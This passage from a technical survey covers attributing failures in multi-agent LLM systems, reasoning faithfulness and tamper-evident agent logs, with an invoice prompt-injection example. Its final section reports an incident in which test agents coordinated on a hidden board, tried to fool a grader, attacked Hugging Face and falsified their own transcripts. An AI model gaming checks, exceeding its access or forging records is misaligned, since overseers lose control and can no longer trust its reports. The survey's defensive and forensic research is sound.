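Chen and colleagues describe the difference between the first and last rows as a 76% relative improvement in finding the step, which is a gain of 13 percentage points. This is still a strong argument for storing inputs. A default OpenTelemetry trace would hold less than the least detailed logs in this test.

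Chen and colleagues had the model propose likely steps, restart the system from those points and check what changed. This raised step accuracy only from 30.3% to 33.3%. The gain may be small because TraceElephant's labels also come from experts who read the logs. If a rerun showed that the experts had picked the wrong step, the method's correct answer would be marked wrong.

The benchmark also defines the responsible step differently, as the earliest one at which failure becomes inevitable, given each agent's job. If one agent invents a fact and a fact-checking agent lets it through two steps later, the first agent is responsible under Zhang and colleagues' rule, because its invention was the earliest error whose correction would have saved the run. Under Chen and colleagues' rule, the checker is responsible, because the run was still recoverable until the check failed.

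The two rules would also disagree about the invoice if the payer had been responsible for comparing new bank details with the supplier file. Zhang and colleagues' rule would assign responsibility to a step before the payer's, and Chen and colleagues' rule would assign it to the payer. Both are reasonable policies for assigning responsibility, but no log can show which one to adopt. A score on either benchmark measures agreement with that benchmark's policy.

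Experts who share a definition can still disagree about which agent and step were responsible. Before discussion, TraceElephant's annotators had an agreement score of 0.72 for the agent and 0.64 for the step, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

### Following an error through the log

Most of the newer methods first work out which steps used which earlier results. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) presents EMFA, which starts at the step where the failure shows and works backward through the information that step relied on. It then goes forward again, and a model marks where an error entered, spread, changed or was corrected. A separate search looks for loops in which agents keep trying the same thing without progress. Each search proposes up to two steps, and the model judges, without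 rerunning anything, whether repairing each one would have saved the run.

EMFA, using GPT-4o and without the right answer to the original question, found the decisive step in 32.8% of the Magentic-One logs and 50.0% of the others. This is a large improvement over the best of Zhang and colleagues' three methods from 2025, which found it in 8.8% and 16.6% in the same setting. EMFA's lead over CHIEF, the strongest earlier method in the comparison, is much less certain. CHIEF scored 29.3% and 45.6%, so EMFA found the step in only two more of the 58 Magentic-One logs. Liao and colleagues also took some of the figures for competing methods from other papers instead of running every method themselves. With each of three open-weight models in place of GPT-4o, EMFA found the decisive step in between 24.6% and 29.3% of the Magentic-One logs.

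DeFA, from Deng and colleagues, builds a similar graph but keeps more candidates. It divides a long log into segments and reads each in full beside summaries of the others. A model marks suspicious steps, traces what fed them and what they affected, and picks one. Deng and colleagues ran every method in their comparison on the same logs with the same models. These are some of the percentages with GLM-5.2, the model that gave DeFA its best results:

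| Method | Who&When, agent | Who&When, step | Who&When Pro, agent | Who&When Pro, step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole log at once | 62.5 | 17.9 | 67.4 | 69.7 |
| Step by step | 46.7 | 27.2 | 66.3 | 69.0 |
| Binary search | 54.9 | 31.5 | 60.7 | 64.3 |
| DeFA | 72.3 | 52.7 | 85.4 | 80.3 |

As of October 2026, DeFA's 52.7% accuracy appears to be the best result for finding the responsible step on the complete Who&When set. The next best method in the comparison scored 43.5%. Much of DeFA's lead comes from the links between steps. When Deng and colleagues hid these links from the model at the final stage but still showed it the same candidate steps, accuracy fell to 40.2%.

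DeFA fails in two ways. In about 17% of the logs, the labelled step is not on the list of candidates. In the rest, the model fails to pick it from the list slightly more than a third of the time. DeFA still does poorly on long logs, finding only 17.2% of the decisive errors in logs of 33 to 130 steps.

Scores are much higher in the table's right-hand columns because Who&When Pro's failures are artificial. *ReCast* (2026) reports that the benchmark's builders took successful runs, injected one error into each and kept the 12,326 that then failed. The resulting labels are more reliable than expert judgment, since each run succeeded without the error and failed with it. But the responsible step is also easier to find. When the same model reads the whole log at once, its accuracy is 69.7% on Pro and 17.9% on the original. A natural failure may contain several mistakes, some of them harmless,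 and the Pro logs in this test also seem to be shorter. A disputed run is likely to be more similar to those in the original set.

Training a dedicated model is another option. ASCon, by Jiang, Ran and colleagues (2026), represents each step as a list of numbers and adds information from neighbouring steps. It treats earlier and later steps separately, because earlier steps show whether a step was reasonable and later ones show its effects. On its own test data, it identified the right agent in 81.0% of cases and the right step in 63.3%, with the step result nearly 11 points above the next best method. Those logs aren't from Who&When, so the step result can't be compared with DeFA's. ASCon also gives only a probability for each step, with no reasoning that the party blamed could contest.

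### Why the decisive error may not be the instruction

These methods choose among the steps in a run, so none of them could identify the fraudster's email, which came from outside. In the invoice run, the two most likely candidates are the orchestrator telling the payer to pay what the reader sends (entry 3) and the reader passing on an unverified account number (entry 6). Correcting either would have kept the money from the fraudster. Under Zhang and colleagues' rule, the answer would be entry 3 because it came first, provided the annotator considered it a mistake. That finding is useful for redesigning the system, but it doesn't identify the text that supplied the account number.

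An agent may also follow a bad source exactly. *BLADE* (Guo, Long and Zhang, 2026) therefore separates where information came from and where it went wrong. In one of its examples, the information came from a program, which correctly found that the two US presidents' birthplaces farthest apart are Braintree and Honolulu. The next agent introduced the error by misreading the result as Honolulu and Quincy, and that pair went into the final answer.

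BLADE estimates which earlier steps each step depended on, then examines the most likely dependencies. For each one, a model chooses from nine labels, which describe whether the agent used its source properly, introduced an error (for example, by misreading the source or adopting a claim without checking it), or passed on or repaired an existing error. A model then reads the whole log with these labels and can overrule them.

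Guo and colleagues found that a map of dependencies alone gave mixed results. Adding the labels improved step accuracy by 2.4 to 3.4 percentage points on all four sets of logs where they tested them. On three of those sets, checking every handoff was no better than checking only the 13% to 23% that looked most relevant.

In the invoice run, whether the reader's message counts as the responsible step would depend on how it is labeled. The reader copied the account number accurately, which sounds like proper use of a source, but it also adopted a stranger's claim without checking it, which BLADE counts as introducing an error. The right label depends on whether the task required a check, and the bookkeeper didn't mention bank details in the request. An auditor would need the company's payment rules, which aren't in the log.

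A bigger difference between failure attribution and tracing a harmful action is that every log in these benchmarks comes from a failed task, while a harmful action can occur in a task that appears to succeed. The furniture maker's agents paid the right amount for an approved invoice, as the bookkeeper asked, so an automatic checker that looked only at the supplier's name and the amount would record a success. Likewise, an agent that answers a question correctly but also sends the customer list to a stranger would pass if only its answer were checked. Conversely, the film count failed because an agent misread a table, even though there was no bad instruction. A high score for finding mistakes like that one is weak evidence that a method can find an injected instruction.

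### Does the recorded reasoning name the cause?

Some logs include *recorded reasoning*, the chain of thought that the model wrote before it acted, but this reasoning may leave out what caused the action. To test this, researchers give a model the same question with and without a hint that points to a particular answer, such as a remark that an expert prefers option B. If the model switches to B when the hint is added, the hint probably made the difference, and the researchers check whether the model mentioned it in its reasoning. In effect, they run a removal test and compare the result with the model's explanation.

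Anthropic used this design in a 2025 study and reached the conclusion in its title, *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. For open-weight models, *Lie to Me* (2026) examines how faithful the reasoning is, and *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examines differences between what a model writes while thinking and what it writes in its answer. Those differences matter to an investigator because some harnesses store the full answer but only a summary of the reasoning.

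Suppose, for example, that a hint changes the model's answer to 50 questions, and the reasoning mentions the hint in 20 of them. The reasoning is faithful in 40% of cases, and an investigator who relied on it would miss the cause in the other 30 questions. The true figure may be a little different, since a model sometimes changes its answer by chance. Somebody also has to decide whether a passing mention of the hint counts as disclosing its influence.

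The design detects influences that the reasoning leaves out, but not cited reasons that made no difference to the answer. To find such a reason, the experimenter would have to remove it and see whether the model still gave the same answer.

With several agents, even accurate reasoning may not identify the source, since the paying agent could truthfully cite only the message it received from the agent that read the email. If the reading agent's reasoning mentions the email, the investigator can test the email first instead of testing every item in that agent's context. The email could still be the source even if the reasoning doesn't mention it.

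### When only the final text survives

All of this assumes that there is a log. In *Auditable Agents*, Nian and colleagues also consider cases where someone copies the agents' output into a report or an email without the log, or where several companies each have only part of the log. They report experiments with implicit execution tracing, which hides a statistical signature in the text itself. Nian, Cao and colleagues (2026) describe the method in *When Only the Final Text Survives*.

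Each agent has a secret key. While the agent's model is writing, the software uses the key to make some tokens slightly more likely than they would otherwise be, in a pattern that also depends on the preceding words. Later, an auditor who holds a register of all the keys scores the text against each agent's pattern:

```
score(agent, position) = average match between the agent's pattern
                         and the next w tokens
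```

A single token can match by chance, but a long run of matches is unlikely to, so the auditor moves a window of w tokens along the text. The auditor finds the points where the best-scoring agent changes and assigns each passage between two such points to the agent with the best score.

The main experiments used groups of four to six agents arranged in a chain, a star or a tree. The method assigned 82% to 87% of tokens to the right agent. The passages it recovered overlapped with the true ones by 81% to 84%, measured as shared tokens divided by all tokens in either passage. It also recovered most of the order in which one agent's text followed another's, with a similarity to the true order of 0.91 to 0.95, where 1 is perfect.

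A harder test used transcripts from Who&When. The researchers removed every agent's name, used the signatures to restore the names, and then tried to identify the agent responsible for the failure. They succeeded in 21.5% to 24.5% of cases, compared with 0% to 4.2% for other methods. That is an improvement, but the method would still identify the wrong agent about three times in four. They also tested transcripts with scrambled boundaries between speakers and with sensitive details blanked out.

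Much of what an auditor needs could not be recovered. The order of passages in a final document doesn't show which agents sent messages to each other. Nian and colleagues say that the method can't check whether an action complied with a policy or repair an altered record. It also has to be running when the agents write, so it doesn't work on text written without it.

The method assumes that every agent's operator cooperates and is honest. The tests covered accidental damage, and Nian and colleagues leave open how well the signatures would survive deliberate attempts to remove them. Anyone who obtained an agent's key could presumably write text that carried its signature. The research group that built the method also tested it, and acknowledges that independent replication would strengthen the evidence.

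A signature identifies who wrote the words, but their content may have come from somewhere else. Suppose only the payer's closing report survived from the invoice run, and it recorded a payment of £8,400 to Marlow Timber's account ending 4471. If the report were long enough, an auditor could show that the payer wrote it. The account number came from the email, but it would carry the payer's signature like the rest of the report. The fraudster had no key, so nothing in the text would point to him.

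## Logs that reveal tampering

Any account of the payment depends on a saved log or text. If an employee of the furniture maker changed the account number in the log before the investigator arrived, an ordinary log would not show the change, and a removal test would start from a false record. Cryptographers found ways to expose such changes long before language-model agents existed, and developers are now adapting them to agent logs. These methods add little overhead and work well as long as somebody outside the company holds a short piece of data from the log. But they protect only what the harness wrote, so they can't supply a link to the email if the payment's entry lacks one.

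### Chaining the entries

A *cryptographic hash function* turns data of any length into a fixed-length number, called a hash. SHA-256, which most of the designs below use, produces a 256-bit hash, usually written as 64 characters. The same data always gives the same hash, but changing one digit of an account number in the data gives a completely different hash. Nobody knows a practical way to find two pieces of data with the same SHA-256 hash, or to recover data from its hash other than by guessing.

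In a *hash chain*, each entry's hash also covers the entry's number and the hash before it:

```
h_i = H(h_(i-1), i, entry_i)
```

Here is a log of three entries, with invented hashes shortened to four characters:

```
1  bookkeeper: pay the approved invoices    h_1 = H(0000, 1, entry_1) = 7c1e
2  reader: the account ends in 4471         h_2 = H(7c1e, 2, entry_2) = a94b
3  payer: paid the account ending 4471      h_3 = H(a94b, 3, entry_3) = 20d8
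```

Suppose a forger changes 4471 in entry 2 to 9902, the account on file, to make it look like the payer made the mistake. Anyone who recomputes the chain now gets 5f37 for entry 2 instead of a94b. The forger can replace the stored a94b with 5f37, but then the hash of entry 3 becomes e61a instead of 20d8.

Cutting off the end of the log is easier. If the forger deletes entry 3 and its hash, the other two entries still pass every check, and the log shows no payment. A forger who controls the whole log can also change entry 2 and recompute the hashes from there on, which gives a consistent chain ending in e61a. Either change can be exposed only if somebody kept a copy of 20d8 elsewhere. That short value is enough to detect changes to any entry up to that point, and it doesn't reveal what the entries contain.

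*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) tested a chained log of 10,000 entries by editing and deleting entries at ten positions. The chain exposed the changes at nine positions but missed those to the final entry. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) reports that its log has the same weakness because it doesn't record how long the chain should be.

The writer and the checker also have to hash exactly the same bytes. If one program writes the amount as 8400 and another writes 8400.0, they get different hashes for the same payment. Designs therefore specify one *canonical* encoding. *aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) uses the formula above and sorts each entry's fields before hashing.

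### Signatures and forward integrity

Anyone can compute a hash, so a chain alone doesn't show who wrote it. A *message authentication code*, such as HMAC, mixes a secret key into the hash. This suits a company that checks its own log, but checking a code requires the same key as making one. Kodathala acknowledges that the aiAuthZ gateway could forge the codes on its users' messages, so those codes prove little to an outsider who distrusts the gateway's operator. With a *digital signature*, the writer signs with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. Because the latest hash depends on every entry, one signature on it covers the whole log.

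Nian and colleagues rank log protection on four levels, from lowest to highest: none, append-only, hash-chained and signed. Even at the highest level, the furniture maker could rewrite its own log and sign the new version. But if it had already given the bank a signed copy of the old hash for entry 3, its signatures on two different hashes for that entry would prove that it had changed its account.

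An intruder who takes over the machine may also get the signing key. *Forward integrity*, a property that Mihir Bellare and Bennet Yee defined, means that a break-in doesn't let the intruder alter earlier entries unnoticed. Bruce Schneier and John Kelsey's audit log of 1999 achieves this by changing the secret key after every entry. In simplified form:

```
K_(i+1) = H(K_i), then erase K_i
```

The auditor keeps a copy of K_1 and can compute every later key from it. An intruder who breaks in at entry 6 finds only K_6 and can't work back to K_5. They can write false entries from that point on but can't change entries 1 to 5. They could delete entries 4 and 5, but without K_4 they couldn't replace them. But if the furniture maker kept its own copy of K_1, it could rewrite the whole log.

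### Checking one entry without reading the rest

To check entry 5 of a long chain against the latest hash, an auditor needs every later entry as well. This is slow, and the company may not want to disclose them. A *Merkle tree* solves both problems by hashing the entries in pairs, then hashing the pairs of hashes, until one hash is left, the *root*. This is the tree for the furniture maker's original eight entries:

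```
                      root
                /              \
           n1-4                  n5-8
          /    \                /    \
      n1-2      n3-4        n5-6      n7-8
      /  \      /  \        /  \      /  \
     1    2    3    4      5    6    7    8
```

To prove that the email in entry 5 is part of the log, the company gives the auditor that entry and the hashes of entry 6, n7-8 and n1-4. The auditor combines them in order and checks that the result matches the root. This is an *inclusion proof*. It reveals nothing about the other entries except their hashes, and it grows very slowly as the log gets longer. *Right to History* (Zhang, 2026) reports that a proof for a log of 10,000 entries takes 14 hashes, or 448 bytes.

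A *consistency proof* shows that a company has only added to its log. Suppose the company gave the auditor n1-4, the root of the first four entries, on Monday and the root of all eight entries on Friday. To prove consistency, the company supplies n5-8, the hash covering the last four entries, and the auditor hashes n1-4 and n5-8 together. If the result matches Friday's root, the first four entries are unchanged.

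Scott Crosby and Dan Wallach designed data structures for tamper-evident logs in 2009. Their proofs were about 3 kilobytes for a log of 80 million events, according to Zhang. Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs of website certificates, uses Merkle trees to protect billions of them.

Neither proof stops a company from keeping two versions of its log and showing one to the auditor and the other to the bank. Each version has its own valid root. The auditor and the bank would discover this only by comparing roots or by looking up the root somewhere they both trust.

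### Putting the root out of reach

*Anchoring* means placing the latest hash or root with an outsider. Bindschaedler and colleagues compare several ways to do it, including these three:

| Anchor | What it does | What the outsider has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Timestamp authority | Signs the hash together with the time | The authority |
| Transparency log | Adds the hash to a public Merkle tree | The log's operator, or witnesses who also sign its roots |
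| Blockchain | Stores the hash in a ledger that many computers copy | That the ledger stays available and nobody can rewrite it |

Bindschaedler and colleagues favour a blockchain for disputes between companies that never agreed on a timestamp authority or a transparency log. The parties still need to know which blockchain account belongs to the company that keeps the log. Otherwise that company could anchor two versions of its log from two accounts and later disclose whichever suits it. For a company with one regular auditor, they think a timestamp authority or a transparency log may be cheaper and simpler.

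An anchor proves only that the log existed by a certain time. If the furniture maker altered an entry at two o'clock and anchored the log at three, the anchor would protect the altered version. More frequent anchoring leaves less time for tampering but costs more. Bindschaedler and colleagues estimate that anchoring 100,000 events in batches of 100 would cost $6,885 on Ethereum, a large public blockchain, but $2.30 on a cheaper network built on top of it. They measured the computing work on a test network and assumed the prices. At one event a second, each batch would take 100 seconds to fill. Batches of ten would reduce this to ten seconds and raise the cost on the cheaper network to about $23.

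These batches suit a busy agent better than the furniture maker. At eight entries a week, a batch of 100 would take about three months to fill, so a small company should anchor its log at fixed time intervals instead.

### Four designs for agents

Kodathala's aiAuthZ keeps its log on a separate machine that the agent has no credentials for, so an injected instruction can't make the agent edit it. The user's software attaches an authentication code to each message. Before a tool call runs, a gateway on the separate machine identifies who sent the latest verified message, checks whether that person may make the call, and adds its decision to the log's hash chain. A gateway administrator could still rewrite the whole log, and only an outside copy of the latest hash would expose the change.

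The gateway logs only the calls that reach it. When Kodathala tested two agent programs with their built-in tools switched on, the model used a built-in tool to carry out the sensitive action without going through the gateway. The resulting log would pass every check without the action in it, which illustrates Zhao's proof that an intact log may still be incomplete. Kodathala's strongest remedy is to keep the passwords for outside services on the gateway, so that calls that bypass it can't use them.

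Zhang's system, PunkGo, is for people who run agents on their own computers. A trusted program, the kernel, checks each action against the agent's permissions and records it in a Merkle tree. When Zhang changed one of five events directly in storage, that event's inclusion proof no longer matched the original root. The design doesn't defend against anyone with administrator access to the computer, who could rebuild the tree.

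PunkGo's kernel also relies on the agent's own report of what happened. The agent runs a command itself and then submits hashes of the input and output, and the kernel checks only the submission's format. The kernel does not log rejected actions, including blocked attempts like the one in Nian and colleagues' email scenario.

Bindschaedler and colleagues' Agent Flight Recorder combines a chain, a Merkle tree for each batch and a blockchain anchor. Each anchored root also covers the previous one, so a missing batch leaves a visible gap. In tests, the full system detected every edit, deletion, reordering and *fork* (a second version of the log that splits off from the original). Without the anchor, the chain and the trees missed the forks. The Merkle tree caught changes to the last entry because it already held that entry's hash. This works only if the forger can't rebuild the tree too, so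 it again depends on an outside copy. Bindschaedler and colleagues don't aim for completeness, and they warn against trusting entries written after an intruder has taken over the machine.

*A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (Brömme, 2026) proposes the fourth design in response to the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, in which agents tried to alter transcripts. Organisations would put only hashes on a blockchain, immediately for high-impact events, such as human approvals and calls to outside tools, and in periodic batches for routine messages. The paper describes an architecture but reports no measurements.

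Brömme notes that if several agents anchor their own events on a blockchain, the recorded order may depend on fees and network delays instead of the order of the work. Brömme therefore adds a controller that numbers the events and links them before anchoring. A compromised controller could still discard the real message and anchor a harmless substitute, which would pass every later check.

### What the protection costs

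Aegis is a program that checks each of an agent's tool calls before it runs. Nian and colleagues report that it added a median overhead of 8.3 milliseconds per call over 1,000 consecutive calls, and that the slowest 1% took more than 23 milliseconds. The overhead includes extracting the arguments, a network round trip, classifying the risk and checking the policy. Hashing and signing probably account for very little of it.

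Other designs include less in their timings. In *AuditWeave* (2026), recording an event with chaining takes only 0.022 milliseconds, though that is 93 times slower than adding it to a list in memory. *Authenticated Workflows* (2026) gives separate times for signing, verifying and updating the chain, which together take about 0.2 milliseconds. *Proof of Execution* (2026) reports 2.7 milliseconds per execution, including 0.8 milliseconds for sealing the record.

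| System | What the time covers | Milliseconds |
|---|---|---|
| Kodathala's aiAuthZ | One authorisation decision | 0.006–0.030 |
| *AuditWeave* | Recording one event in a chain | 0.022 |
| Bindschaedler and colleagues' recorder | Recording one event, median | 0.048 |
| *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* | All checks on a request with one tool call | 0.17 |
| *Authenticated Workflows* | Signing, verifying and chaining | about 0.2 |
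| Zhang's PunkGo | Checking and storing one action, median | 0.7–1.3 |
| *Proof of Execution* | Policy decision and sealed record | 2.7 |
| Aegis | The complete check before a tool call, median | 8.3 |

The differences probably reflect what each team timed more than the quality of the designs. Kodathala says each decision includes two encrypted database writes, but 0.03 milliseconds would be remarkably fast for those, so the figure may cover only the policy check. Bindschaedler and colleagues describe their 0.048 milliseconds as added time, but plain logging took 0.020 in the same test, so the actual increase is about 0.028. Even the slowest median is small compared with a model call, which usually takes seconds.

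### Receipts from the tool that did the work

An outside service can act as a second writer by issuing signed *receipts* for the calls it receives. Figuera (2026), in *Notarized Agents*, describes a protocol for this called Sello. It works as follows:

1. The agent presents an authorisation token, which contains the public encryption key of the agent's owner. A signature on the token stops the agent from substituting another key.
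2. The service carries out the call and writes a receipt with the type of action, the result, the time, and hashes of the input and output.
3. It encrypts the receipt so that only the owner can read it, signs it with its own key and publishes it in a transparency log.
4. The owner finds the receipts through a hash of the token, checks the signatures and decrypts the contents.

If the furniture maker's bank used Sello, the receipt would prove which payment instruction the bank received. The harness couldn't forge the bank's signature, and the harness's operator couldn't delete the receipt from the public log. The owner would still need the original arguments to compare with the hash. An outside auditor who knew the token could count the receipts but would need the owner's key to read them, which is a problem if the auditor is investigating the owner.

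Receipts also contain very little information about instructions. The bank never received the email, so it could confirm the account number but not where the number came from. An action that involves no outside service leaves no receipt, and Figuera acknowledges that a service could collude with the operator. Services also have no reason to issue these receipts today, which may be the largest obstacle.

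Most of the other receipt schemes that Figuera surveyed leave the signing to the agent or to software that its operator controls. In *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026), the harness signs a receipt for every tool call with a key that the model can't read, so the model still can't produce a valid receipt for an invented call, although the operator could.

### Logs that the hardware vouches for

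A *trusted execution environment* is a protected part of a processor that runs a program out of reach of the machine's administrator. The chip hashes the program's code and signs the hash with a key that traces back to the chip's manufacturer, a process called *remote attestation*. If the recorder ran there and kept its signing key inside, an outsider could check that an unmodified recorder had signed each log entry.

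Bindschaedler and colleagues suggest running the gateway for tool calls in such an environment, which would make it harder for a call to bypass the recorder. They leave this to future work. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) calls adapting this hardware to language models a significant engineering challenge.

The outsider also has to know what the attested program does. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) explains that a company with secret code can prove that the code ran correctly without proving that it was trustworthy. According to *VET Your Agent* (2025), the hardware works well for agents that run an open model locally, but no single type of proof is enough for an agent that calls a model over the internet. *Agentic Witnessing* (2026) warns that attackers may also extract secrets by measuring a chip's timing or power use. The company still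 controls the disk, so it could restore an older copy of the log unless someone outside the company held the latest hash.

### Binding the action to its instruction

All of these methods would work perfectly on a log that contained only "send_payment, status ok". To be useful in tracing the payment, an entry has to include the arguments, the identifier of the step that called it, and the hash of every instruction or other text that the model received. For the payer's and reader's steps, that might look like this:

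```
entry 8
  parent:         hash of entry 3  (instruction to the payer)
  inputs:         hashes of entries 3, 6 and 7
  proposed call:  send_payment, Marlow Timber, £8,400, account 4471
  executed call:  send_payment, Marlow Timber, £8,400, account 4471

entry 6
  parent:         hash of entry 2  (instruction to the reader)
  inputs:         hashes of entries 2, 4 and 5
  message:        Marlow Timber, invoice 1182, £8,400, account 4471
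```

An investigator can follow the inputs from the payment to the reader's message and then to entry 5, the email. Entry 3 leads back to the bookkeeper's request in entry 1. If the harness stored the email in a separate file and the entry held only the file's name, someone could replace the file and the chain would still pass its checks. With the email's hash in the entry, the replacement wouldn't match the hash.

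The entry needs both versions of the call because a harness may change a call after the model requests it and before it runs. The recorder built by Bindschaedler and colleagues keeps the two separate. It also has fields for the hashes of retrieved sources and for the parent event in another agent's log, which could link the furniture maker's record to one that Marlow Timber's agent kept. None of its eight fields is specifically for the user's request, so the harness would have to log the request separately. The recorder omits the model's reasoning by design, partly because providers may forbid logging it.

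Well-chosen fields also make a log much easier to search. In a simulated injection, a text search for the policy check returned 79 entries, while a search of the structured fields returned only the relevant one. Bindschaedler and colleagues chose the questions and planted the failures themselves, and they compared against plain text logs, so the advantage over a good existing audit system may be smaller.

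A protected link can still point to the wrong instruction. In aiAuthZ, each tool call must carry the identifier of the user's latest verified message. If the bookkeeper asked about holiday dates while the agents were still paying invoices, the next payment would carry that question's identifier. The gateway would correctly record who was using the agent, but not which request led to the payment.

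*Epistemic Guard* (2026) makes the type of source part of the signature. It uses different keys for different types, such as explicit user statements and verified tool results, and provides no way to sign the model's own prose or untrusted text from a tool. A fraudster's email therefore couldn't be signed as a user's instruction through the normal interface. But all the keys come from one master secret, so anyone who holds it can sign as any source.

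Hashed inputs make a removal test more convincing because an opponent can check that the investigator used the original inputs, but the hashes don't replace the test.

### Deleting personal data from a permanent log

The more completely an entry records the cause, the more personal data it is likely to contain. *Actions with Receipts* (2026) warns that receipt logs may keep sensitive content and identifiers that link records to one another, and recommends collecting less data and limiting how long companies keep it. If a sole trader asks the furniture maker to delete their bank details from the log, removing the entry would break the chain.

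The usual way to delete logged content without breaking a hash chain is to store the content separately and keep only hashes in the chain. Kodathala's aiAuthZ clears the encrypted content after a set period but keeps the row, and logs the deletion as a new entry. The chain remains valid, and an auditor can still see the gateway's decision.

However, a hash can sometimes be used to recover deleted content. For example, a UK account number has eight digits, so someone who knew the rest of the hashed content could try all 100 million possibilities on an ordinary computer until one matched. Adding a long random value to the content before hashing it, and deleting that value along with the content, prevents this. Another solution, which Zhang proposes but PunkGo doesn't yet include, is to hash the encrypted text instead of the original and destroy the key when the data must be deleted.

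Bindschaedler and colleagues encrypt each event with its own key, so a company can let an auditor read three events out of a thousand. The software computes these keys from a key for the whole batch. Deleting a single event's key therefore doesn't make the event permanently unreadable, because the company can compute the key again. The company has to destroy or replace the batch key, which may affect other people's records. By the same reasoning, it would also have to deal with the master secret from which the software computes the batch keys. Bindschaedler and colleagues say that whether destroying keys satisfies the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, depends on the jurisdiction, on how long the company keeps its records and on whether the remaining data can still identify someone.

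Deleting the email's text also removes evidence. An investigator can no longer match the account number to the text or rerun the reader's decision, even though the chain still passes every check. A company could exploit this by deleting the text as soon as a dispute began. aiAuthZ logs each deletion, so an auditor could at least see whether the company deleted the text before or after Marlow Timber complained.

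## Reconstructing the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face

One person could check all eight entries in the furniture maker's log in an afternoon. In July 2026, investigators had to do the same job for about 1,200 real agents. OpenAI was testing these agents' hacking skills when they began exchanging messages on a board that nobody at the company had set up. About 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. The investigators established in detail what happened and followed requests from one agent to another, but they couldn't test whether any particular request had changed what happened.

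Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, describe what they found in six days at OpenAI's offices. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt is the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. OpenAI published its own technical report on the same day, 26 August. On 16 July, Hugging Face had disclosed the attack, and later that month it published a technical timeline, which Willison (2026), in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*, calls extremely detailed.

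### An impossible task and a shared server

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking tasks. Each task gives the agent a target program with a particular vulnerability, and the agent must use it to retrieve a *flag*, a piece of data that proves it broke in. The instructions ruled out every other method. But some of the vulnerabilities don't lead to the flag, so nobody could solve those tasks as instructed. OpenAI reports that no model has solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the board were among those 198.

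OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents in parallel and meant to keep them isolated. But they all downloaded software from the same internal server, and on 8 July one discovered that it could create folders there, which other agents could see. After deciding its task was impossible, it created a folder whose name was a request for help. Other agents found the folder and replied with folder names of their own.

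Within hours the agents had worked out how to calculate the flags without breaking into anything. They had also read the published ExploitGym paper and concluded from it that an automated scorer would check their transcripts and reject calculated flags. As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, OpenAI used no such scorer, so the agents could have submitted the flags and passed. Instead, hundreds of them looked for ways to fool the scorer, and some hoped to learn how it worked from data on Hugging Face. One cause of the attack was therefore a false belief that the agents took from retrieved content, even though the paper gave them no instructions.

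### Two investigations of one attack

The day after Hugging Face's disclosure, OpenAI contacted the company, but only as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity on its servers. The next day, its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with an outside service. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials after the attack. Its own investigation had also found the address of OpenAI's software server and the same outside storage account. Each company had its own record of the attack, and the matches between the records showed that both were investigating the same one.

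Hugging Face's timeline covers about 17,600 actions, according to a passage quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026). Hugging Face's investigators reconstructed the actions from logs that the attacker had left on a code sandbox (skybrian, *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*). noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* lists 7,677 actions for 11 July, nearly twice as many as for any other day. Traffic on the agents' message board peaked on the same date.

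The timeline describes the attacker as "an autonomous AI agent" driven by several OpenAI models. The number of agents and the requests between them come from OpenAI's records. Hugging Face could have reconstructed every action on its servers without learning who had asked for it.

The two investigations were connected four days after Hugging Face's disclosure. By contrast, OpenAI learned only in August that a Medicare portal had been accessed in June. Such a delay makes reconstruction harder because companies replace servers in the meantime. Even in the Hugging Face case, OpenAI had moved its agents on 6 July to a new software server that lacked the messages earlier agents had left on the old one. OpenAI says it preserved the old server's storage, but Wijk and colleagues saw only one transcript from before the move.

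### A million entries and 1,300 transcripts

Wijk and colleagues had about 1.2 million entries from the message board. More than a million of these were fragments of some 6,000 files, which the agents had split up because each entry could hold only a short text. About 63,000 were ordinary messages. The investigators also had about 1,300 transcripts, each containing one agent's recorded reasoning, its tool calls and their results. Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens.

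The investigators didn't have all of this at the start. OpenAI first gave them about 80 transcripts and then another 200, which it had chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. The investigators checked these against the board and found most of the activity missing. OpenAI did its own check and estimated that they had roughly 30% of it. For their third visit, OpenAI searched the ExploitGym runs of 7 to 13 July for the board's address and supplied all 1,196 transcripts that contained it.

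The investigators had taken "PHASEONE", which many messages mentioned, for a stage in one of the agents' projects. From the larger set of transcripts, they learned that it was the name of an agent, usually one that had handed out hundreds of assignments. They also discovered that some agents had falsified tool calls in their own transcripts. A report based on the first 285 transcripts would have missed an important coordinator and overestimated the transcripts' reliability.

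### Finding who wrote and read each message

The board didn't verify names, so any agent could post under another's name. On 13 July one agent admitted that it had done so by accident and triggered an action nobody wanted. The agents then began signing important messages, and by the end of the day 19 of them had published keys and sent 429 signed messages. At least one agent seems to have acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

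Wijk and colleagues therefore looked for each message's author in the transcripts. If an agent's transcript contains the tool call that created a message, that is much better evidence of who wrote it than the name on the message. The investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol, one of OpenAI's models, do most of the searching.

To find out who had read a message, they had the same model go through every stretch of every transcript and list the five most important messages the agent wrote and the ten most important it read. Matching the two lists gave them a database of about 110,000 messages, many with known writers and readers. They think this count is too high, partly because it includes messages that agents tried and failed to post. The model also scored each reading from 1 to 5 by how much the message changed what the reader did. Because the model judged influence from a finished log, the doubts about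 failure attribution apply to these scores too.

To estimate how complete the transcripts were, the investigators drew 100 messages at random and tried to trace each one:

| Result of the search | Messages |
|---|---|
| Found the tool call that wrote the message | 93 |
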